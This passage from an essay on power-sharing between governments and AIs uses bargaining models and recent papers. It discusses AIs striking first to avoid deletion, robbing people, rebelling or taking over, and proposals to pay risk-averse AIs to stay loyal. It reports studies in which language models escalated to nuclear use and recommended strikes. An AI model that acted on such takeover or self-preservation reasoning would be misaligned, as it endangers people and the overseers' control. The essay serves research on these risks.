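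Weaker states could still keep the deal in place. Suppose that a side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the total military strength. If A's strength has grown to 9 while B's is 1, A wins with probability 0.9 and expects 0.8 from war, so it will not settle for the 0.6 it gets from the deal. If other states with a combined strength of 3 would fight for B, A's chance of winning falls to 9/13, or about 0.69. War is then worth only 0.59 to A, so A keeps to the deal. The other states need only a third of A's strength, but they must be willing to fight a much stronger power. Walter warns that joint guarantees are less credible, because hesitation by any member encourages doubt about them all.

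Refusing to supply the side that breaks the deal would be less dangerous than fighting it. Taiwan could withhold chips, and the Netherlands could withhold the machines that make them. Their leverage would last until that side learned to make its own or seized the factories.

Courts cannot enforce the central promise of power-sharing, which is not to start a war for total control. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that such a contract is worthless, because the winner could destroy the court and there might be nobody left to sue. The paper is about people and AIs, but the same is true of two governments. Courts can enforce smaller bargains, such as payments for energy or chips. They can also rule on who broke a deal, which would help weaker states turn against the same side at the same time.

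Markets can raise the cost of war. In the running example, suppose war would also end trade worth 0.06 of the prize to each side. Each side's cost of war rises from 0.10 to 0.16, so peace saves a total of 0.32 instead of 0.20. When A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the deal no longer has to break, because any share for A between 0.74 and 0.76 suits both sides before and after the rise.

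Some evidence suggests that trade makes peace more likely. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as with conflict, and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But heavy trade did not stop Britain and Germany from going to war in 1914.

### One law for AIs and people

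No human army or court could punish an autonomous AI agent for breaking a deal with another AI. Human institutions could help only if the AIs chose to use and enforce them.

In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson argues that good law matters more than giving machines the right values. He compares choosing future machines to choosing a country to move to. A worker would look for useful trading partners and little crime, and would not care much about the locals' values. A retiree with no skills to sell would mainly need the locals to respect property. Hanson therefore hopes that people could live comfortably among far more capable machines under a shared law. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that AIs that wanted what people want would in principle be far better than AIs that merely traded with people. Hanson's approach is more useful if nobody can reliably build such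 AIs.

In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace suggests why AIs wouldn't exclude people from the law's protection. On her account, law works because a very large group has committed to siding with anyone the strong try to dominate. To rob a minority, plotters have to recruit a majority, and anyone they approach may report them. A successful robbery also sets a precedent for further robberies.

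Suppose ten equally strong AIs each own 9.9 per cent of the world's wealth, and people own the remaining 1 per cent. If the AIs rob people, each AI's share rises to 10 per cent. But if the robbery adds a 1 per cent chance that each AI will lose everything in a later robbery, its expected share is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 per cent, the same as before.

Both protections weaken if an obvious line separates the robbers from their victims. Each AI can then guess that the others will join in and that only people will be robbed. Grace therefore thinks it would be terrible to give people and AIs separate laws. A wide variety of AIs, including mixtures of human and machine, would blur the line, and so would trade and friendship between people and AIs.

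History suggests that such a line can be very dangerous. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the property of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism and used the proceeds to find more victims. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to do business with Portugal, but the seizures continued.

In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai replies to Hanson that AIs which can merge will not need law to keep the peace. Easy coordination would also remove both obstacles Grace describes, because AIs that could read each other's code would have less to fear from informers and could credibly promise not to rob each other next. So Hanson's argument works best for AIs that find it hard to trust each other, which may be true of early AIs but perhaps not of their successors.

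AIs could also gradually build their own institutions. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein imagines them starting with strikes against the companies that use them, then pooling money for research and voting on joint decisions. Later they might pay for a police force to protect them from hostile people and other AIs, and eventually collect taxes. That force could keep the peace among AIs without protecting any human property. Goldstein suggests letting AIs take part in democratic institutions instead, which might also keep people and AIs under one law.

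### A right to own and trade

Salib and Goldstein want governments to give AIs three legal rights: to make contracts, to own property and to sue those who harm them. They have in mind AIs with their own aims and roughly human abilities. Such AIs could do enormous damage but would risk defeat in a war.

Under present law, such an AI belongs to a company that may delete it at any time. This gives the AI a reason to strike first, and people a reason to shut it down before it does. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma. If people and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

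A promise never to delete AIs would not solve this, they argue. It would benefit AIs only at people's expense, so the AIs would expect people to break it eventually. Trade, by contrast, benefits both sides. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court can enforce a bargain of that size. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

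This calculation treats distant gains as equal to immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein think that discounting the future would generally just mean more exchanges, but it can matter more than that. If each exchange is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth

3 / (1 − *d*),

which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. A party that values next year at 95 per cent of this year would need about 86 exchanges a year. With fewer, peaceful trade would never be worth as much to it as a successful attack, however long the trade lasted.

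Even when trade is worth more, a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking. Salib and Goldstein accept this but think granting the rights would help by showing that people intend to cooperate. The rights would also give AIs something to lose, so courts could deter them with fines. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs rights to privacy, to improve themselves or to copy themselves freely, because an AI could use these to become much stronger or to hide its strength.

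Salib and Goldstein's proposal is meant for a world where human courts still have power over AIs. If autonomous AIs had already divided the world among themselves, property rights from a human court would matter only as far as the AIs chose to respect them. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the rights would not help with an AI that could defeat people while losing almost nothing.

### What people could still sell

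Trade can keep the peace only while each side has something to offer. Even a side that is worse at everything can have something to offer because of *comparative advantage*, the ability to produce something while giving up less of other things than someone else would.

Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or make 20 repairs with a day's computing power, while a person can produce one design or make two repairs in a day. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only half a design. If the AI trades two designs for each repair, the person can make two repairs and receive four designs, three more than they could have produced in that day. The AI gives up four designs instead of the ten it would have given up to make the repairs itself, so it gains six.

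The AI could copy itself and let the copies do the repairs, but the copies would need chips to run on. If the AI is short of chips, hiring people still makes sense, because people do not need chips to live. But suppose it is short of energy, and the energy that keeps a person alive for a day could instead power enough machines to make four repairs. If the person makes only two, the AI would do better to take the energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI in this position might let people starve. They add that a more powerful AI might develop fusion power and run short of chips instead, which would make people useful again.

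Comparative advantage shows only that trade is better than no dealings at all. A strong AI could also take what the other side owns. The person in the example gains from selling repairs, but that trade would not protect them if the workshop were worth more to the AI than the repairs.

### When the winner can run everything

Conquerors have usually depended on the people they conquered. A ruler who seizes a foreign factory needs people who can operate it, and they may flee or refuse to work. This makes trade more attractive than conquest, even for the stronger side. But an AI could send thousands of copies of itself to run whatever it seized. If it captured a rival AI's files, it might be able to copy the rival's skills.

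In another post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai argued that advanced AI would make size a much greater advantage. Economies of scale are savings from doing more of something, such as paying once for research and using it in a hundred factories. Large organisations of people lose some of these savings to agency costs, but copies of one AI might lose much less.

Suppose A and B each own half of an industry, and each can make 110 by trading with the other. In a war, A wins with probability 0.6 and each side loses 20. If the winner has to run the loser's half without its workers, the whole industry is worth only 150. A then expects 0.6 × 150 − 20 = 70 from war and B expects 40, so both prefer to trade.

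Now suppose that the winner can run everything with copies of its own AI, and that one large operation is worth 270. A expects 142 from war and B expects 88, for a total of 230. The two halves run separately are worth only 220, so no division would satisfy both, even if B paid A to keep the peace.

A and B could instead combine the industry peacefully and share the 270. But if B hands its half to A, it has to trust A to keep paying, which is a commitment problem again. A joint AI might solve it, but it would end their independence. Human governments would face much the same choice as autonomous AIs if their AI could run whatever they conquered.

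The savings may be smaller than this. Hanson's doubt about uniform copies applies too, since a rival's specialists may know things that a winner's copies would take years to learn. Two AIs that developed very differently might keep needing each other for a long time.

### One superintelligence or several?

Rivalry among AIs might protect people if law and trade do not. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein (2023) argue in *The Polarity Problem* that people would probably be safer with several superintelligences, meaning AIs far more capable than any person, than with one. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with humanity. If one defeats all the others, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome, whereas if many share power, about a tenth of them will be aligned. People might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

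With ten AIs whose chances of being aligned are independent, the probability that at least one is aligned is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

The probability that most of the ten AIs are aligned is only about 0.00015, so the outcome depends heavily on what an aligned minority could achieve. Ten AIs would be much safer than one if a single aligned AI could insist on decent treatment for people, but far more dangerous if the majority could defeat it. Each AI's chance of being aligned may also not be independent of the others', because developers who use similar methods could give all ten the same flaw.

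Several superintelligences might also not coexist for long. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the first AI to become powerful enough will try to disable the others. It succeeds if it can prepare its attack before the next AI has caught up and prepared a defence. For example, an attack that takes 30 days to prepare would fail if the second AI were 15 days behind and needed three days to build its defences, but would succeed if the second AI were 60 days behind.

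If the AIs do survive together, a long war between them could kill people as bystanders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that frequent wars could make a single AI the safer option. If the AIs make peace instead, they may do so at people's expense. Suppose two AIs each hold 40% of the world, people hold 20%, and neither AI is aligned. If the AIs can take people's share without losing anything and divide it equally, each ends up with 50%. Their rivalry protects people only if one of them would do better by defending people than by helping to take their share.

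People could try to make robbing them less profitable. Salib and Goldstein raise the possibility of a "dead hand", a system that would destroy resources valuable to AIs if they took over. This would protect people only if the AIs believed it would work and could not disable it first. Without such a deterrent, people would be safest with AIs that trusted each other enough to avoid war but not enough to agree on whom to rob. AIs that became better at making promises could find both easier, like the AIs that divide up space in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

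## How much each side wants and how it treats risk

A ruler may keep a deal even when no guarantor would punish a breach and the rival has nothing the ruler wants to buy, because half a country already provides nearly everything the ruler could enjoy from a whole one. Territory has *diminishing returns* for this ruler, meaning that each additional unit matters less than the one before. Diminishing returns make people *risk-averse*, so they prefer a certain amount to a gamble that would bring the same amount on average. AIs might not be risk-averse, and some people might not stay that way.

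### A certain quarter or an even chance of everything

Suppose that a party values a share *x* of a territory at √*x*. The whole territory is worth 1 to it and a quarter is worth 0.5. A 50 per cent chance of everything, with nothing otherwise, is worth

0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.5,

so this party finds a certain quarter just as good. A party that values shares *linearly*, so that each unit matters as much as the last, would demand a half.

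A party that fears death will settle for even less. Suppose the √*x* party has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, but considers defeat as bad as total victory is good. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to it, so it would settle for 4 per cent of the territory, since √0.04 = 0.2.

This caution can keep the peace even if war destroys nothing. Suppose A would win with probability 0.6, as in the running example, but neither side loses anything by fighting. If both value shares linearly, A needs 0.6 and B needs 0.4, so only one division avoids war. If both value a share *x* at √*x*, A will accept 0.6² = 0.36 and B will accept 0.4² = 0.16, so any share for A between 0.36 and 0.84 suits both. A deal would be possible even if both badly misjudged their chances. If each were 70 per cent sure of victory, each would still accept 0.49, and those shares add up to only 0.98.

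Risk aversion also helps when one side is about to grow stronger. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, A will need a share of at least 0.9² = 0.81. B will concede up to 0.84 today, so a share for A between 0.81 and 0.84 is acceptable to both sides before and after the rise. Parties with linear utility had no such division, even with war costs of 0.1 each.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher William MacAskill says he thinks people in rich democracies rarely rebel in large part because they have a lot to lose and little to gain, and their lives are fairly secure if they do nothing. The argument is weaker for a leader who expects prison or execution after giving up power. Such a leader has little to protect by settling and may prefer even a poor gamble.

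### The bolder side takes more

Caution makes peace more likely, but it can leave the cautious party with a worse deal. The table keeps A's chance of winning at 0.6 and the cost of war at zero, and assumes the parties settle halfway between the least A will accept and the most B will concede.

| | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious (√*x*) | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
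| A linear, B cautious | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| A cautious, B linear | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Both linear | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A is the stronger side throughout, but it gets less than half if only B is willing to gamble. Each side therefore has a reason to appear more willing to gamble than it is, just as it has a reason to exaggerate its strength.

A government could go further and let an AI with linear preferences decide between war and peace. If only A did this, its share would rise from 0.60 to 0.72. If B did it too, A's share would fall back to 0.60, and the two would have no room for error left. Neither would want to be the only one with a cautious negotiator, so both would have to agree not to hand over the decision, and find a way to check that the other complied.

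### When war costs almost nothing

For linear parties, the bargaining range exists only because war is costly. If each side's cost falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the range narrows to 0.59–0.61, and even a small honest disagreement about who would win can lead to war. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.63 and B puts A's chance at 0.60, A will demand at least 0.62 and B will concede at most 0.61, so they fight. A deal now fails once A's estimate of its chance exceeds B's by more than two percentage points, compared with 20 when each side's cost was 0.1.

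War between AIs might destroy little of value to the survivor, relative to what is at stake, if it could quickly replace its losses or if the prize were large enough. A war that ruined the Earth would be a tiny loss to an AI bargaining over thousands of galaxies, although it would be nearly a total loss to the people living here. But if both sides could destroy whatever the other built, the winner might inherit very little, and there would be a wide range of deals that both sides preferred to war.

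Making war less destructive would make little difference to two risk-averse parties, because both would prefer a wide range of deals to fighting even if war destroyed nothing. Risk aversion therefore matters most when the other reasons for peace are gone.

### Rulers who never have enough

An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would value resources roughly linearly, because a second galaxy could be turned into about as many paperclips as the first. Human rulers value extra resources less once they have enough food, houses and safety, but some human goals have no natural limit, such as spreading a religion to as many worlds as possible or creating as many happy people as possible.

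Suppose a ruler cares equally about personal comfort, which any small share provides, and about a cause that benefits in proportion to the territory the ruler holds. A defeated ruler would lose both. With a 60 per cent chance of winning everything, war is worth 0.6, while a share *x* is worth 0.5 + 0.5*x*, so the ruler will accept any share above 0.2. If comfort makes up only a tenth of what the ruler cares about, the smallest acceptable share rises to about 0.56. If the ruler could live comfortably in exile after losing, it rises to 0.6, the same as for a linear AI.

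Advanced AI could move rulers in this direction by making them so rich that their comfort is assured. MacAskill also acknowledges that many people start out risk-averse and then reason their way to moral views on which twice the resources do twice the good. He adds that even they are risk-averse about money today. That may be because the best uses of a few million dollars run out quickly, which would be less true of a few million planets.

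Selection could have a similar effect without anyone changing their mind. If 32 rulers each staked everything on five double-or-nothing bets in a row, each at even odds, about one would survive, with 32 times what they started with. Rulers who declined the bets would still have what they began with. After a long period of this, the strongest party could well be one that likes risk. This applies to people as much as to AIs, so power-sharing between governments cannot rely on human caution.

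### What the parties could trade or threaten

Parties that want different things can often both get most of what they want. Suppose a government values keeping the Earth at 0.9 and its share *s* of space at 0.1√*s*, while an AI wants as much space as possible and hardly cares about the Earth. If the government keeps the Earth and 1 per cent of space, it gets 0.9 + 0.1 × √0.01 = 0.91 out of a possible 1, and the AI gets 99 per cent of space. The three AIs in the AI Futures Project's scenario make a similar but less lopsided bargain.

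However, the government's preferences may later change. If its citizens came to value space linearly, the same deal would give them 1 per cent of what they then cared about, and they could not reopen it. In the same interview, MacAskill proposes that nobody settle other star systems before 2100, because humanity is not yet ready to decide how to divide space.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to expect disagreements to grow as people get richer. People with very different values agree today on curing diseases and ending poverty, since health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has enough of both, they will have to decide how to use the remaining resources. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might want to fill the universe with blissful minds that have few desires, which someone who thinks satisfying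 people's desires is what matters would consider nearly worthless. AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and faulty logic, but people who start with different values might still reach different conclusions.

Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore put more hope in compromise than in agreement. They think that if only a narrow range of futures is close to the best possible, the most likely way to reach one is for some people to aim for it and trade with the rest. They add that this works only under the right conditions.

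One such condition is presumably that nobody can profit from threats. Suppose that B can spend 1 per cent of its resources on something A finds horrifying, such as creating minds that suffer, and that A considers this as bad as losing a fifth of the world. A would then give up nearly a fifth of the world to prevent it, even though B doesn't want to do it. If A threatens B in the same way, both may spend heavily on making threats and defending against them, and the gains from trade could disappear. Parties with linear values are especially vulnerable, because a bigger threat is always worse for them. A power-sharing deal would therefore need to ban such threats as well as attacks.

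### Paying AIs that dislike risk

If caution helps keep the peace, developers could try to build it into AI, as Elliott Thornley and MacAskill propose in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They worry about an AI that has aims its developers did not intend and might rebel. If it values resources linearly and has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it loyal. Nobody would want to give up that much, and the AI would probably not believe the offer.

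They suggest training AIs to value wealth of *w* dollars at roughly

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*).

This can never exceed 1, however large *w* becomes, and it is already about 0.98 at $394. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability 0.50, and that people would keep a promise to pay it with probability 0.51. Rebellion is worth at most 0.50 to it. A promise of $394 is worth about 0.51 × 0.98, which is very slightly more than 0.50 before rounding, so the AI cooperates. Spread over time, the payment comes to about 10 cents a day.

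Paying a much less cautious AI would also be affordable. If the 0.01 in the formula were 0.000001, the AI would treat bets of around $1,000 almost as a linear party would, but it would still give up its even chance of the universe for about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. An AI that is too cautious, however, might steal a certain $10 instead of working for a larger but uncertain payment.

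Risk aversion makes it easy to agree on shares but doesn't solve the commitment problem, because an AI this risk-averse would accept almost any share if it were confident enough of receiving it. If A and B were two such AIs and A had a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, A would accept a tiny share as long as it was clearly more than 60 per cent sure that B would keep the deal. If A's chance of winning rose to 90 per cent, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure, and a larger share could not make up for weaker trust.

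Thornley and MacAskill argue that a risk-averse AI need not be a poor negotiator against a bolder rival, because it would be cautious only about its own resources. Hedge funds pay traders in ways that encourage them to take risks with the fund's money, even though most traders are cautious with their own. A government could likewise pay its AI according to how well it bargained for the country.

Promises to AIs are hard to make credible. An AI usually cannot sue, and its developers control nearly everything it sees, so any offer might be a test. Thornley and MacAskill recommend actually paying AIs, since small payments are cheap and build a track record. Developers could also set up a charitable trust with a legal duty to honour deals with AIs. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill compares this to the foundations that look after people whose bodies have been frozen, because nobody can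 have a contract with a dead person. A company could also publicly promise never to use a particular password with a false statement. The AI would have to recognise the password without revealing it, and current AIs are bad at keeping secrets.

Several objections remain:

- An AI that is almost certain to win will not take the deal. The proposal is meant for earlier AIs, which could help people make later ones safe.
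- The AI might spend its wages on a rebellion. Thornley and MacAskill answer that a dictator who gives generals expensive wine hardly adds to the power they already have from commanding troops.
- A rival could offer more. Thornley and MacAskill expect an AI to trust its usual employer over a stranger, but a rival government with its own record of paying AIs would not be a complete stranger.
- Training for caution might bring other traits with it, such as timidity, because training an AI in one narrow habit can change its behaviour elsewhere.
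- The AI's preferences might change as it learns or redesigns itself, and AIs that value resources linearly might gradually gain power over those that do not.

The most practical doubt is whether caution learned at low stakes would carry over to very high ones. Developers can offer an AI a real choice between $40 and an even chance of $100, but not one with the universe at stake. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to be cautious with low stakes and then offered it astronomically high ones. Before training, it chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", 2 per cent of the time. The best training methods raised this to around 70 per cent, a large change given that the stakes differed by 98 orders of magnitude. But an AI that still gambles about 30 per cent of the time would not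 be a safe partner, and Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the method is not yet a reliable failsafe.

### AI models playing rulers

Several studies from 2026 put language models in simulated crises. The results give some idea of whether models will accept a compromise or a loss, though the studies do not measure risk aversion directly.

The most detailed study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, which could differ from the announcement. Eight of the actions were concessions, ranging from minimal ones to complete surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position,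 which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost all four matches against other models. When it knew which turn would be the last, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. This resembles a leader who gambles because settling would mean ruin. A partner that had watched only the games without deadlines would have badly misjudged how it would act under one.

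The rules may partly explain this. Every game had a winner, so a model that conceded something got no lasting peace in return. Random accidents also made some actions more violent than the models had chosen, and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. But in one game, where GPT-5.2 played against itself in a dispute over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear threats in 40 turns, although one slowly lost territory throughout. That side put up with the loss but did not formally concede anything.

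*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) tested models on a real dispute, the American campaign to acquire Greenland. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games. The United States acquired the island peacefully in only 1.9 per cent of the games that Adl and Williams counted as clean, and only three of the eight models achieved this. The most successful, DeepSeek V3.2, did so by dealing with Denmark instead of Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the instructions suggested that the United States might use coercion. These results mainly suggest that pressure makes models less willing to settle. The low rate of peaceful acquisition is weaker evidence that models resist compromise, because a government can refuse to hand over territory and still compromise in other ways.

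In both studies the models played human governments, so their choices may have reflected expectations about how such governments behave. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) comes closer to power-sharing between AIs, because its models played simply as "agents". In each round, two agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. An agent did best if it attacked alone, second best if neither attacked, third best if both attacked, and worst if only the other attacked. Four models played 320 games, divided equally among four versions of the game.

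| | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, length unknown | 65% |
| Three agents, length unknown | 81% |
| Two agents, ten rounds announced | 100% |
| Two agents that could send messages, length unknown | 42.5% |

In the basic version, nearly all the wars began in the first round. The effect of messages is encouraging, given that an agent could promise peace and then attack. The result for announced endings suggests that an expiry date could make a power-sharing deal less stable. However, the agents could not divide anything, so the game shows how they behave when they fear a surprise attack, but not what share they would accept.

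### AI models advising rulers

If governments share power, the advice AI gives leaders matters more. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a fictional country that was about to lose a contest over resources. The country could win at once by launching a nuclear strike, and its rival could not retaliate. In English, eight of the nine models recommended the strike in at least 90 per cent of 30 runs. Five recommended it at least 79 per cent of the time even when the country was already certain to win.

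The strike could not fail, so recommending it was not a gamble. The instructions also said that the leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians. The study therefore shows that most of these models would not accept defeat when the rules guaranteed victory without any stated harm, but they might weigh a real war differently. Their advice also varied with language. When the country was losing, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended the strike 90 per cent of the time in English but 43 per cent in Japanese.

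Advisers looked more restrained in a broader test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 expert-written scenarios. In crises, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. When the researchers asked a model the same question about a crisis five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases.

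The arms control scenarios are closest to a power-sharing deal. Models had to advise a state either to cooperate with an agreement or not to. GLM-4.7 advised against it 72 per cent of the time, while ERNIE 4.5 advised cooperating 59 per cent of the time. Jensen and colleagues then repeated a few of the questions but let the models reject both answers and write their own. The models did so in 14 of 24 cases, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A leader who asks an AI only whether to sign may therefore miss a compromise it would have suggested.
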